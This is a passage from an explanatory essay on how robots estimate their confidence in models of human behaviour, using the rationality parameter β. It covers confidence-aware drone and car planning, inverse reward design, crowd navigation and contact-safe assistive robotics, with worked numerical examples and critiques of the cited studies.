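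The robot could try to remedy this by learning how the person makes decisions at the same time as it learns what she wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always find some useless ones when it tries to infer both from the same behaviour.

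In the Boltzmann formula, for example, reversing the sign of β and of every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. A robot using the formula therefore cannot distinguish somebody who skilfully keeps a cup low from somebody who wants it high but reliably does the opposite. Bobu and colleagues rule out the second case by not allowing β to be negative. The assumption is sensible, but observing the person's choices could never confirm it.

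Skalse and Abate also worked out which errors in the model of a person are harmless. They assume an observer who knows how the person would act in every situation and may consider any reward function. If this observer uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β, it still correctly ranks all the possible ways of behaving, because the error only scales the inferred reward up or down. The robot in the worked example had seen only one motion and had only two hypotheses, so a wrong β could mislead it.

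Even for this ideal observer, a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If the observer is wrong about what the person expects her actions to do, it may not even learn which behaviour she would like best. These proofs concern guarantees, so they don't show that a slightly wrong model usually does much damage. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

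A robot can decide whether to be careful without knowing why its explanations fail. Whether it lacks a feature or misunderstands how the person moves, it cannot predict her well and should not learn much from what she just did. The cause matters when the robot tries to fix the problem. If she was only struggling with the arm and the robot asks which requirement it has missed, the question will waste her time, and her answer may lead the robot to add a feature she does not care about.

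### People who are mistaken about the world

A person with an ordinary aim can also look inexplicable because she has a false belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give the example of skidding on an icy road. The driver did not want to skid, and her steering might have been fine if the road had behaved as she expected. To a robot that assumes she understands the ice, she may look like a poor driver under every hypothesis about her aim, including the correct one. β is low here, as it was in the case of the drone and the coffee spill, although in that case the robot, not the person, was missing information.

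Reddy and colleagues estimate the false belief before inferring what the person wants. They first record her on practice tasks whose goals they know, and search for a version of the physics under which her actions would have been close to optimal. They then use that version to interpret her actions on tasks whose goals they do not know. In a simulated grid world, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method inferred the wrong rewards from a user with false beliefs, but inferred the rewards accurately when given the researchers' estimate of those beliefs.

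They also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The physics that best explained their play ran slower than the real game. The researchers then wrote software that replaced each command with one that would do in the real game what the player apparently expected. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

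This does not prove that the players had those beliefs. The assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30 per cent on average, which might help any beginner. People with slow reactions might play as though the game were slower even if they understood it perfectly. Reddy and colleagues point out that somebody may know the true physics but plan with a simplified version, because the full one is too hard to work out in the moment.

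The method also requires the goals of the practice tasks to be known. With only one such task, any behaviour would fit the assumption that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks makes it harder to explain all behaviour this way, as does assuming that the person's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

Practice tasks could still help a robot interpret a low β. If a person looks erratic even on a task whose aim the robot knows, its model of her is probably wrong. If she looks erratic only on the new task, a missing feature is more likely. In the study by Bobu and colleagues, the demonstrations that avoided the laptop allow this comparison, but the robot does not make it.

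People who are new to a robot arm pose a further difficulty because their behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses what an observer can infer about a learner's preferences, knowing only that her average performance approaches the best possible. The paper proves that the observer can in general identify her preferred action in each situation, but not how she ranks the rest. Stronger results are possible if the learner follows the Boltzmann model throughout, but she would already need perfect estimates of how good each action is to follow it perfectly. The participants in Bobu and colleagues' study had time to practise before giving demonstrations, whereas the new owner of a household robot might not practise first.

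### Alternatives to one estimated number

Most current Bayesian methods of inverse reinforcement learning still require the designer to choose β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which leaves estimating it from demonstrations to future work. In the paper's grid-world tests with few demonstrations, its method worked best when it assumed that the expert was less rational than she was.

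Fixing β at a low value would be a simpler safeguard, but the robot could not then tell good evidence from bad. In the worked example, a robot with β fixed at 0.1 would be 52 per cent sure of "stay low" after either motion C or motion A. It would avoid being misled by C, but it would also learn almost nothing from A, which is a perfect demonstration.

Some newer methods tolerate human error without checking for missing objectives. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) allows for people sometimes answering wrongly when asked which of two motions they prefer. It still assumes that their true reward function is in the hypothesis space, so it offers no protection when the robot lacks a feature they care about.

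Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each piece of feedback. They work on language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as a doctor's tendency to stick to a first diagnosis. As that probability rises, β falls from close to 1 towards 0, and the choice counts for less in training. The estimate is based on the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids the bias on a tricky question keeps full influence.

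The researchers built training data in which, by default, three out of four choices favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the adjusted β preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. But the researchers constructed these choices from test questions with known answers, and the biases of real people may be harder to spot.

This idea is useful for robots because β comes from a separate judgement about the person's choice, not from how well the available hypotheses fit it. If such a judge rated a demonstration as normal but none of the robot's hypotheses could explain it, a missing feature would become the more likely cause of the poor fit. Horter and colleagues did not test this, and a judge of guided arm movements would need to be able to recognise clumsy or mistaken ones. The separate β that Merker and colleagues give each feature is closer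 to the original method, but it can reveal neglect only of features the robot already has.

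## How does low confidence change the way a robot moves around people?

When β is low while a person is guiding a robot's arm, the robot can stop and ask her what she wants. A drone that meets someone walking across a room can hardly do that, because she may be past it before it finishes asking. In the study by Fisac and colleagues, the drone instead uses β to set how widely it spreads its forecast of her future position, and the forecast determines where the drone may fly.

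### From a footstep to a flight plan

The drone is a small quadcopter (a helicopter with four rotors) that has to reach a set point in a room 3.66 metres square. It is programmed to assume that the person is walking to a known place by the shortest route. For each step she could take, it adds the distance she would walk to the distance that would remain, so the step with the lowest total points straight at her goal.

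Infrared cameras track her position about 235 times a second. The drone uses each change in position to work out which step she took, then applies Bayes' rule to update its belief over about ten values of β. It considers only a few values because it has to finish each update almost immediately.

For each β, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of every step she could take next, and so of every place she could be a moment later. To predict further ahead, the drone repeats the calculation from each of those places. It then weights the results by the probability it assigns to each β. The forecast for a given β is narrow and points at her goal if β is high, but spreads out in all directions if β is low.

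The drone then searches for a short, quick path made of points, each with a place and a time. At each point, it adds up the probability that the person will be close enough to collide. If the total is over 1 per cent, a limit the designers choose, the drone discards that point and every path through it. Fisac and colleagues point out that a forecast can give some probability to a very wide range of places, so a drone that accepted no risk might barely be able to move. The drone repeats the whole procedure as the person walks.

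A low β widens the forecast, which usually rules out more paths, and the drone takes the most efficient path left. The planner has no explicit rule that makes the drone careful when β is low.

### How little doubt it takes

Suppose the person reaches a spot where she can go ahead at a cost of 0, or left or right at a cost of 2 each. The drone wants to cross on her left. The Boltzmann model gives the chance that she goes left as

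$$P(\text{left}\mid\beta)=\frac{e^{-2\beta}}{1+2e^{-2\beta}}$$

With two possible values of β, the forecasts are:

| | Ahead | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| β = 0.1 | 38% | 31% | 31% |

Under the 1 per cent limit, the drone may cross on her left if it is certain that β = 3, but not if it is certain that β = 0.1. If it is unsure, it mixes the two forecasts. When it assigns probability *p* to β = 0.1, the chance that she goes left is 0.31*p* + 0.0025(1 − *p*), which passes 1 per cent when *p* is about 2.5 per cent. The drone therefore has to give up the crossing while it is still more than 97 per cent sure that its model describes her well.

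### Why old evidence has to fade

A person can walk predictably for a while and then change her mind. If the drone weighted all its evidence equally, a long predictable stretch would make it very slow to notice the change. Say it starts with even odds between the two values of β and she takes twenty steps ahead. Its belief in the low value falls to about four in a billion. If she then turned left, she would have to take four steps left in a row before the drone gave up its crossing, and by then she might have walked into it.

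Fisac and colleagues deal with this by moving the probabilities of all the β values slightly closer together between updates, so that older observations gradually count for less. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply a similar rule to cars:

$$b_{\text{next}}(\beta)=(1-\epsilon)\,b(\beta)+\epsilon\,b_0(\beta)$$

Here *b*₀ is the belief the robot started with and ε is a small number, unrelated to the alarm threshold in the previous section. If ε is 2 per cent in the example, belief in the low β can never fall below 1 per cent. While the person walks straight ahead, this belief settles at about 1.6 per cent, so the drone may cross. A single step to the left raises the belief to 67 per cent, and the drone has to abandon the crossing immediately. The person must then take six steps straight ahead before the drone may cross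 again.

Forgetting too fast also causes problems. At ε = 5 per cent, belief in the low β would never fall below 2.5 per cent, so the drone could not cross on her left however predictably she walked. Designers therefore have to choose the rate of forgetting and the collision limit together.

### The drone's own errors

The drone does not follow its plan exactly. The planner models it as a point that can move in any direction at up to 0.25 metres per second, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate, and draughts push it about. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, an existing method that calculates beforehand how far the drone can stray from its plan under the worst disturbances the designers allow for. FaSTrack also supplies the controller that keeps the drone within that bound, which for the quadcopter is a box around the planned position.

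The planner enlarges the danger zone by the size of the box. Without tracking error, the drone has to stay out of a square 30 centimetres wide, centred on the person. If the box were 20 centimetres wide, the square would grow to 50 centimetres and cover nearly three times the area, so it would include more of the person's forecast positions. The planner assumes the worst case for the drone's position within the box and uses probabilities only for the person's position, so the chance of a collision at each moment is no greater than the forecast probability that she is inside the enlarged square.

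This bound applies separately to each moment of a flight. Fisac and colleagues score a whole path by its riskiest moment, so a path with three moments of 0.9 per cent risk each stays within the limit, although the chance of a collision somewhere along it could be from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent. They accept that this score can understate the risk, but argue that the drone can change its plan as soon as the risk rises. That is reasonable for a drone that replans many times a second, but it is a weaker assurance than a bound on the whole flight. The 2018 paper describes the resulting paths as "collision-free with arbitrarily high probability". The longer journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), adds that this holds "to a good approximation".

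### Did it keep the drone away from people?

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. One version of the quadcopter estimated its confidence, β, as it flew. The other two kept β fixed, at 0.05 (almost no confidence) or 10 (high confidence). They measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to arrive. They plot these results and give few exact figures.

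When people walked straight across a clear floor to a goal the drone knew, all three versions, including the one that estimated β, were about equally safe and quick. The researchers had expected the version with low confidence to be slower.

In the setting with the undetected coffee spill, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while both versions with a fixed β came closer. The drone that estimated β also reached its destination first. When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three versions kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β arrived several seconds earlier.

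Oddly, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the one that estimated β, and Fisac and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps its long detours kept it in the person's way, since she walked at about four times its top speed. The 1 per cent limit may also have contributed, because a rule of this kind doesn't guarantee caution when confidence is low. In the worked example, low confidence raised the predicted chance of her going left because she had only three places to go. In a real room she has many more, and a very uncertain forecast can spread so thinly that no single spot reaches 1 per cent. If the drone thought she was equally likely to be anywhere in the room, a square 30 centimetres wide would hold only 0.67 per cent of the forecast, and the planner would let the drone fly there. The tracking error enlarges the square, which would exceed the limit once it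 was about 37 centimetres wide, so it is unclear whether this happened in the study. It would happen more easily in a larger room.

Fisac and colleagues tested only two fixed values of β, at opposite extremes. A drone with β fixed at a sensible middle value might have done nearly as well as one that estimated it, at least in these three settings. The drone also existed only in simulation, so the people whose walks were replayed could not respond to it.

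In a demonstration, the researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person. Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), illustrates the danger of misplaced confidence. In one case, the confidence value β is fixed at 20, the forecast is badly wrong and the drone collides with the pedestrian. When β is estimated instead, the drone avoids the pedestrian even though she turns unexpectedly.

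### Detour, wait or stop

In the spill setting, the drone responded to low confidence (a low β) by flying further around the person. It made large detours with β fixed at 0.05 and a slight detour when β was estimated. With β fixed at 10, it held its course and came dangerously close to the person. Fisac and colleagues do not report that the drone slowed down, and its top speed was the same at every β.

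A drone of this kind can also wait. Bajcsy describes a test with two quadcopters and two people who step around each other, which the drones' model of walking does not include. The drones' forecasts of the people's movements widen, and one drone waits while a person goes past. That drone has lower priority, so it has to plan around the other drone as well as the people. When the people have separated and the forecasts narrow again, both drones finish their flights.

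Whether a drone waits or detours depends on how its planner penalises each option. The planner in the 2018 study penalises distance flown and time elapsed. Hovering adds only to the time penalty, so waiting is penalised lightly if the designers give time little weight. If they weight time heavily, the drone will do whichever is quicker, which may be waiting when somebody is walking briskly across its path.

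A car on a road has less room for detours. Nakamura and Bansal start from a neural network that predicts how another driver will steer and accelerate, with a standard deviation for each prediction. Their confidence parameter, β, scales that standard deviation. At β = 1 the robot uses the network's prediction unchanged, and at β = 0.25 the standard deviation doubles. The robot then works out every position the other car could reach by steering and accelerating within the predicted range, and avoids them all.

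Recalculating the reachable positions each time β changes would take too long on the road, so Nakamura and Bansal train a second network beforehand to calculate them for a range of β values. The car then only has to look up the answer for the current value. In one of their scenarios, a driver makes a U-turn that the first network did not predict. A robot car without a confidence estimate detects the turn too late and crashes into her. With the estimate, it detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops before the stop line.

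### What the guarantee assumes

The 1 per cent limit applies to the drone's forecast, so it protects the person only as far as that forecast is accurate. Estimating β makes the forecast more accurate when she does something unexpected, but even at β = 0 it covers only the steps on the drone's list. If the list contains only walking and standing still, the drone will not allow for her breaking into a run, however low its confidence. The drone also has to know where she is. Motion-capture cameras provided her position in the laboratory, and Fisac and colleagues note that a more realistic setting would need other sensors.

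They also assume that the person does not react to the drone, so the drone alone is responsible for avoiding a collision. This is defensible for a light drone in a corridor, because a person who steps aside usually makes a collision less likely. But the assumption can also distort the measurement of β. If the person swerves to avoid the drone, her path no longer leads straight to her goal, and the drone's confidence falls because of its own approach. A wider detour might then be the right response, but it would be based on a misreading of why she swerved.

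Reactions matter more in traffic, where a driver who wrongly expects others to make room may never merge. In Bajcsy's thesis, a robot car joining a roundabout estimates how much the driver beside it is responding to its movements. When the other driver seems to be cooperating, the car guards against fewer manoeuvres and can merge. When the other driver's behaviour fits none of its models, the car goes back to guarding against anything that driver could physically do. In simulation, a car that always guarded against everything sometimes gave up merging even though the other driver was making room, and a car that never checked its model collided.

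### Relying less on exact probabilities

Low confidence has a further weakness, which appears when the robot looks several steps ahead. At β = 0.1 in the worked example, the chance that the person goes left is 31 per cent at each step. If she faces the same choice again and again, the chance that she goes left four times running is only 0.9 per cent, which is under the limit. Someone with an unknown goal on her left would do exactly that. The model treats unexplained movement as a series of unrelated random choices, whereas a person with an unknown goal usually moves with purpose. (In a real room many neighbouring paths end in the same square, so the drop would be less steep.)

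In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that discards every human action whose probability is below a threshold δ and treats the rest as equally possible. The robot then computes all the places the person could reach by any sequence of the remaining actions. It also works out how its belief about the person would change along each sequence, because that belief determines which actions count as likely at the next step.

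If δ is 20 per cent in the example and the robot is sure that β is 0.1, going left counts as likely every time. The places she would reach by going left four times, or forty, therefore stay off limits, however far ahead they are and however many there are.

In the main test, a wheeled robot predicts that a person will walk to one of two goals, but she walks to a point halfway between them. A standard Bayesian forecast assigns too little probability to the middle, and the robot collides with her. With Bansal and colleagues' method, the robot steered safely around her, because walking straight ahead was likely enough under both goals to pass the threshold. They repeated the test with a real robot and a human participant. In the version of the test in Bajcsy's thesis, a robot that guarded against every movement the person could physically make had to leave the area.

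The method still relies on the robot's model of the person to decide which actions to consider. If every action she is likely to take passes the threshold δ under the robot's belief, likely actions cannot take her outside the computed area. This guarantee fails if the belief is badly wrong. In the example, a robot that is certain of β = 3 gives left a 0.25 per cent chance, so any δ above that excludes left. Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a threshold makes the forecast overly optimistic. The robot also can no longer estimate how likely a collision is, so a limit such as 1 per cent no longer has a direct meaning.

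They use the same mathematics to work out how long a robot needs to regain confidence. In one case, the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that a person is moving at random, although she is walking more or less straight ahead. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of the truth. It takes longest if she keeps veering by 15 degrees, which is only just within the model's range for walking straight. At a metre per second she would cover about 11 metres in the longest case, so she would have left most rooms before the robot stopped treating her as unpredictable.

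### When the computer is the slow part

A robot may move slowly around people because its forecasts take a long time to compute, rather than because it has low confidence. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that this slowed earlier robots with confidence estimates in real demonstrations. Those robots' forecasts had to cover every place a person could be at every future moment, and the robots could handle at most two people.

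Lu and colleagues replace this calculation with 8,192 simulated copies of the person, called particles. Each particle gets a goal and a β drawn from the robot's current belief, then takes random steps according to the Boltzmann probabilities. The person is likely to be where many particles end up. Because the particles move independently, a graphics processor can move them all at once.

The forecast for one person, ten steps ahead, takes 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Lu and colleagues describe this as a 300-fold speed-up, but they are comparing it with a plain Python program that took 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. A compiled version took 0.23 seconds on the same ordinary processor, so the graphics processor made the forecast about 29 times faster, and compiling accounts for the rest of the speed-up. Lu and colleagues add that the older method without particles would have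 been slower still.

The delay matters because people and the robot keep moving while the robot computes. Lu and colleagues calculate that a person and a robot approaching each other at ordinary speeds get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second. In 2.5 seconds they would close a gap of six metres.

A wheeled robot using the method patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while people walked between randomly chosen goals. With five people in the room, the robot made 11 forecasts a second and averaged 0.7 metres per second. In another test, with a planner that reacted faster, it forecast the movements of two people 45 times a second and reached 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the top speed of the 2018 drone.

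Part of the gain in speed may come from accepting more risk. The robot's planner heavily penalises a position when the chance of a collision there reaches 10 per cent, ten times the limit that Fisac and colleagues used. In the worked example, a 10 per cent limit would rule out the crossing only when belief in the low β reached 32 per cent, instead of 2.5 per cent. In the five-person test, if the robot found no collision-free path within a tenth of a second, it kept following its previous path.

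With several people in the room, the robot was at first too cautious because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues fixed this by having it assume that a person standing still will not suddenly walk off at speed. This let the robot move, but the assumption fails when someone surprises it by doing exactly that. They also saw near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. People often changed course in response to the robot, which the forecasts do not account for.

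They do not count near misses or compare their robot with one that has a fixed β, so the tests show that confidence estimates can now be computed fast enough for a crowded room, but not how much safer they make the robot. They also do not report how the robot's speed varied with β. Finding out whether low confidence itself slows a robot down would require recording speed and β together on the same machine, with the time per forecast held constant.

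## When does slowing down help, and when does caution fail?

When a robot cannot explain what a person wants, the obvious response is to slow down. A slower robot can stop in a shorter distance and hits less hard if it collides with someone. It also has more time to observe the person before committing to an action, and the person has more time to intervene. How much each benefit matters depends on how the person is moving and which requirement is at stake.

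### What slowing buys

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it is moving at speed *v*, the gap it needs in order to come to rest before they meet is

$$d = 0.1\,(1.6 + v) + 1.6\cdot\frac{v}{2} + \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 2}$$

The robot needs a gap equal to the distance it and the person cover while it reacts, plus the distance the person walks while it brakes, plus its own braking distance. At 1 metre per second the robot needs 1.31 metres, of which the person's walking accounts for 0.96. At 0.25 metres per second it needs 0.40 metres. A slow reaction would remove much of the benefit of slowing down, because a robot that took half a second to react would need 1.14 metres even at the lower speed.

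Factories already use this kind of calculation. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the gap between a worker and a robot, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too short to stop in. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current international standard for installing industrial robots (ISO 10218-2), covers this method in a clause. The 2025 revision incorporated an older, separate specification for robots that work alongside people, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. The calculation doesn't include an estimate of what the worker wants, so it protects her whether or not the robot understands her, as long as she moves no faster than the speed assumed in the calculation.

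These standards do not cover homes. ISO (2025) excludes from Part 2 any place that the public or non-working adults can access, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the companion standard for the robots themselves, excludes household products. The designer of a kitchen robot can use the calculation, but neither standard requires it.

Slowing also softens a collision. At a quarter of its original speed, a robot has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. But the strength of the blow depends on how fast the robot and the person approach each other. If the person keeps walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a robot that slows from 1 metre per second to 0.25 reduces their closing speed by only 29 per cent, from 2.6 to 1.85 metres per second.

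Slowing down also gives the robot a limited number of extra observations, for the same reason. Suppose the robot is four metres from a person and updates its estimate of her ten times a second. Slowing down gives it 160 updates instead of 40 before it reaches her if she is standing still, but about 22 instead of 15 if she is walking towards it. The robot therefore gains far more time to learn by slowing down near somebody seated at a table than near somebody walking towards it in a corridor.

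Slowing down helps when it gives a person time to intervene. An arm half a metre from a laptop reaches it in one second at 0.5 metres per second and in five seconds at 0.1 metres per second. A person who needs two seconds to look up and grab the arm can save the laptop only at the slower speed, and only if she is in the room.

### What slowness cannot protect

A full cup tilted too far spills at any speed, so moving slowly does not by itself stop a robot that has no feature for tilt from spilling the coffee. Slowing down helps only if somebody uses the extra time, for example if the person grabs the cup. The robot cannot easily use the time itself, because more observations don't supply the missing feature.

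Other requirements have nothing to do with speed. An assistant that forwards confidential comments to a supplier does the same harm whether it takes a second or a minute, unless someone reads the message before it is sent.

Moving slowly can also expose more people to the robot. A robot crossing a three-metre hallway takes three seconds at 1 metre per second and twelve seconds at 0.25. If people come through at random, four times as many will arrive while it is in the way. The permanently cautious drone in the study by Fisac and colleagues may have had this problem.

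### Other ways to be careful

A robot has several other cautious actions available, and they protect different things.

| Action | What it can protect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | People nearby, and anything that further movement would damage | The robot is already holding, pressing on or blocking something |
| Keep to the default plan | Requirements that the designers built in | The plan is what the person objects to |
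| Keep a wider distance | Bodily safety, comfort, and objects the robot can detect | There is no room, or moving away from one thing means approaching another |
| Avoid irreversible effects | Vases, files and other things that nobody can restore | The harm leaves no lasting trace, as with discomfort |
| Plan for the worst plausible objective | Features the robot has but whose importance nobody settled | The robot has no feature for the requirement |

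The woman pushes the arm away because it passes too close to her body. If the robot ignores the push and keeps to its plan, it avoids learning the wrong lesson about the table but continues to crowd her. If it moves away from her, it may carry the coffee over the laptop. If it stops, it protects both her and the laptop for the moment but does not deliver the coffee.

Avoiding irreversible effects also gives the person time, often much more than slowing down does. An assistant told to free up space by deleting old documents could first move them to a folder from which the person can restore them. If she notices a week later that one was the only copy of a current project, she can still recover it, even though the assistant didn't know it mattered. But the robot needs to know which effects are irreversible, so this rule doesn't help a robot that has no concept of breakage.

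### Planning for the worst plausible objective

To take the last action in the table, the robot first has to work out which objectives are plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so her reward function favours short routes, and dirt over grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward function does not penalise because Alice never thought of it. A robot that follows the function literally drives straight through the lava.

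Their solution is to treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration. They assume that she is more likely to write a given function the better the resulting behaviour serves her true aim in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

*w̃* is the set of weights Alice wrote, and *w*\* is the set she truly holds. The vector *φ̃* contains the average features of the robot's behaviour, such as how much grass it crosses, when it follows *w̃* in the training environment. In this formula, β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards, and the robot does not estimate it while it is running.

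There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in *φ̃* is zero and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. What Alice wrote is therefore equally likely whatever that weight is. The robot can conclude that her function gives no evidence about the true weight on lava, even if she gave lava a weight of zero.

That uncertainty has no effect if the robot simply maximises the expected reward, because this is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the path ξ whose worst result is best:

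$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

For instance, suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A direct route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes ten steps and avoids it. On average the direct route scores −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. In the worst case the direct route scores −16 and the detour −10, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

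In grid-world tests, 5 per cent of the squares on the new maps were lava. The robot that planned for the worst case drove onto lava less often than the one that took the reward function literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

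The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar square contained a pot of gold, the robot would go around it too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

They also found that worst-case planning depends on what the robot compares a plan with. If it gives standing still a value of zero under every hypothesis, it will move only when moving is better under all of them, so it stays still when the plausible rewards conflict strongly. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when it measured plans against its typical behaviour in training. They suspect this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and a robot in a very different home might not do as well.

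Inverse reward design still requires that the robot can represent the true objective, at least approximately. It can make a robot careful about a laptop that the robot can detect but that was absent when the designer tested it. It can't make the robot careful about fragility if none of the robot's measurements reflects fragility, though a low β can at least reveal that something is missing.

### The robot that freezes

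A robot that guards against every possibility may find no acceptable action. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

Uncertainty is the obvious explanation. If the robot forecasts each person's movements separately, the areas people could occupy grow the further ahead it predicts, until they fill the room. Estimating β can make this worse, since low confidence usually widens the forecasts. Some researchers therefore tried to keep the forecasts narrow.

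Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better forecasts alone are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Suppose a robot knows exactly where everybody will walk but treats those paths as fixed. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so with enough people no free path remains. Uncertainty about where people will walk can only make this worse. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor, although they would gladly let the robot through.

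People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman prefers to build this into a robot by forecasting its path and the people's paths together, so that each adjusts to the others. As the robot gets closer to someone who does not give way, the evidence outweighs its expectation that she will, and it goes around her. He rejects having the robot assume that everyone will give way to whatever path it chooses, because that would make it aggressive and potentially dangerous.

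Trautman tested a planner that expected cooperation and one that did not in a university dining hall at lunchtime. The robot's top speed was only 0.3 metres per second, and Trautman walked behind it and stopped it whenever he thought a collision was imminent. He stopped it in 63 per cent of 126 runs with the planner that did not expect cooperation, and in 19 per cent of 108 runs with the cooperative planner. The first planner often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls, so moving slowly and staying away from people did not make those runs safe.

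The difference between 63 and 19 per cent overstates the benefit, because the cooperative planner happened to face sparser crowds. Trautman's counts for each level of crowding imply that he would have stopped it in about 32 per cent of runs if it had met the same mix of crowds as the other planner. That is half the other planner's rate, instead of less than a third. He was also judging his own method, and his presence close behind the robot may have affected how people behaved. Both planners failed consistently above about 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

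When a robot has low confidence because it cannot explain what a person is doing, it also has less reason to expect her to cooperate by stepping aside. The fallback in Bajcsy's thesis, guarding against everything another driver could do, is sensible at a roundabout, but in a packed dining hall it would make the robot freeze again.

### Counting a light touch as safe

Keeping more distance does not help when the task requires the robot to be close to a person. A robot that pulls a sleeve up somebody's arm must keep its gripper within a few centimetres of the arm, so it may be unable to rule out contact. *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human* (Li, 2025) proposes counting the robot as safe if it either avoids contact or ensures that any contact has a low impact. Li, Figueroa and colleagues first published the idea in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with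 Uncertain Human Dynamics* (2021).

Li measures the potential impact by

$$\Omega = \frac{(1+e)\,\lVert v_R - v_H\rVert}{1/m_R + 1/m_H}$$

where *v* and *m* are the velocities and masses of the robot and the person, and *e* runs from 0 to 1 depending on how much the two bounce apart. Contact counts as safe if Ω is below a chosen limit.

Because the formula uses relative velocity, backing away can be gentler than stopping. If the person's arm moves towards the gripper at 0.5 metres per second and the robot stops, they meet at that speed. If the robot backs away at the same speed as the arm, the relative velocity is zero.

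The robot learns a model of how the person's arm moves and uses it to compute a region that should contain the hand at each future moment and a range for the hand's velocity. A plan is acceptable if, for every position in that region and every velocity in that range, the robot either avoids the hand or keeps the impact low. Every plan must also end with the robot at rest. If the robot cannot find a new plan, it continues the previous one and then makes an emergency stop.

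In a test with a real robot and a sleeveless jacket, the planner that allowed light contact finished in 25 seconds. Li reports that this was 78 per cent less time than the planner that had to avoid all contact, which implies the stricter planner took nearly two minutes. The time saved depended heavily on how tightly the armhole confined the robot. It was large when the gripper had to stay within 8 or 8.5 centimetres of the arm, but at 9 centimetres the two planners took about equally long. The recordings come from one run per condition, with a person who kept the elbow straight.

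The industrial standard ISO 10218-2 covers power and force limiting as well as speed and separation monitoring. Under its clause on power and force limiting, a robot may touch a worker if the contact stays within set limits.

A limit on impact does not cover every kind of harm. Li's formula treats the person and the robot as points, so it does not distinguish a tap on the shoulder from a tap on the eye. It also covers only the moment of collision, whereas a caught sleeve can keep pulling. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) addresses this by requiring the force on the person to stay below a threshold throughout the task. But it assumes the person holds their arm still, and *Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports that research on robot-assisted dressing has mostly made the same assumption. That assumption is least likely to hold when the person is pulling away for a reason the robot cannot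 represent.

Contact can also violate a requirement the person hasn't stated. Someone who has a painful shoulder or dislikes being touched may object to contact that the formula counts as harmless. The proposal makes sense for a robot that helps someone dress, where the person has agreed to close contact, but it would be harder to justify for a robot in a corridor.

### When stopping does harm

Li's guarantee depends on the assumption that a person who is safe when the robot makes an emergency stop will remain safe afterwards. This is reasonable for a light arm moving freely, but not for every task. If a robot stops while a sleeve is tight around somebody's elbow, or while it is pinning their hand against a table, the sleeve stays tight or the hand stays pinned. A robot helping an elderly man out of a chair cannot safely stop while he is halfway up, and one that stops in a doorway during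 a fire blocks the exit.

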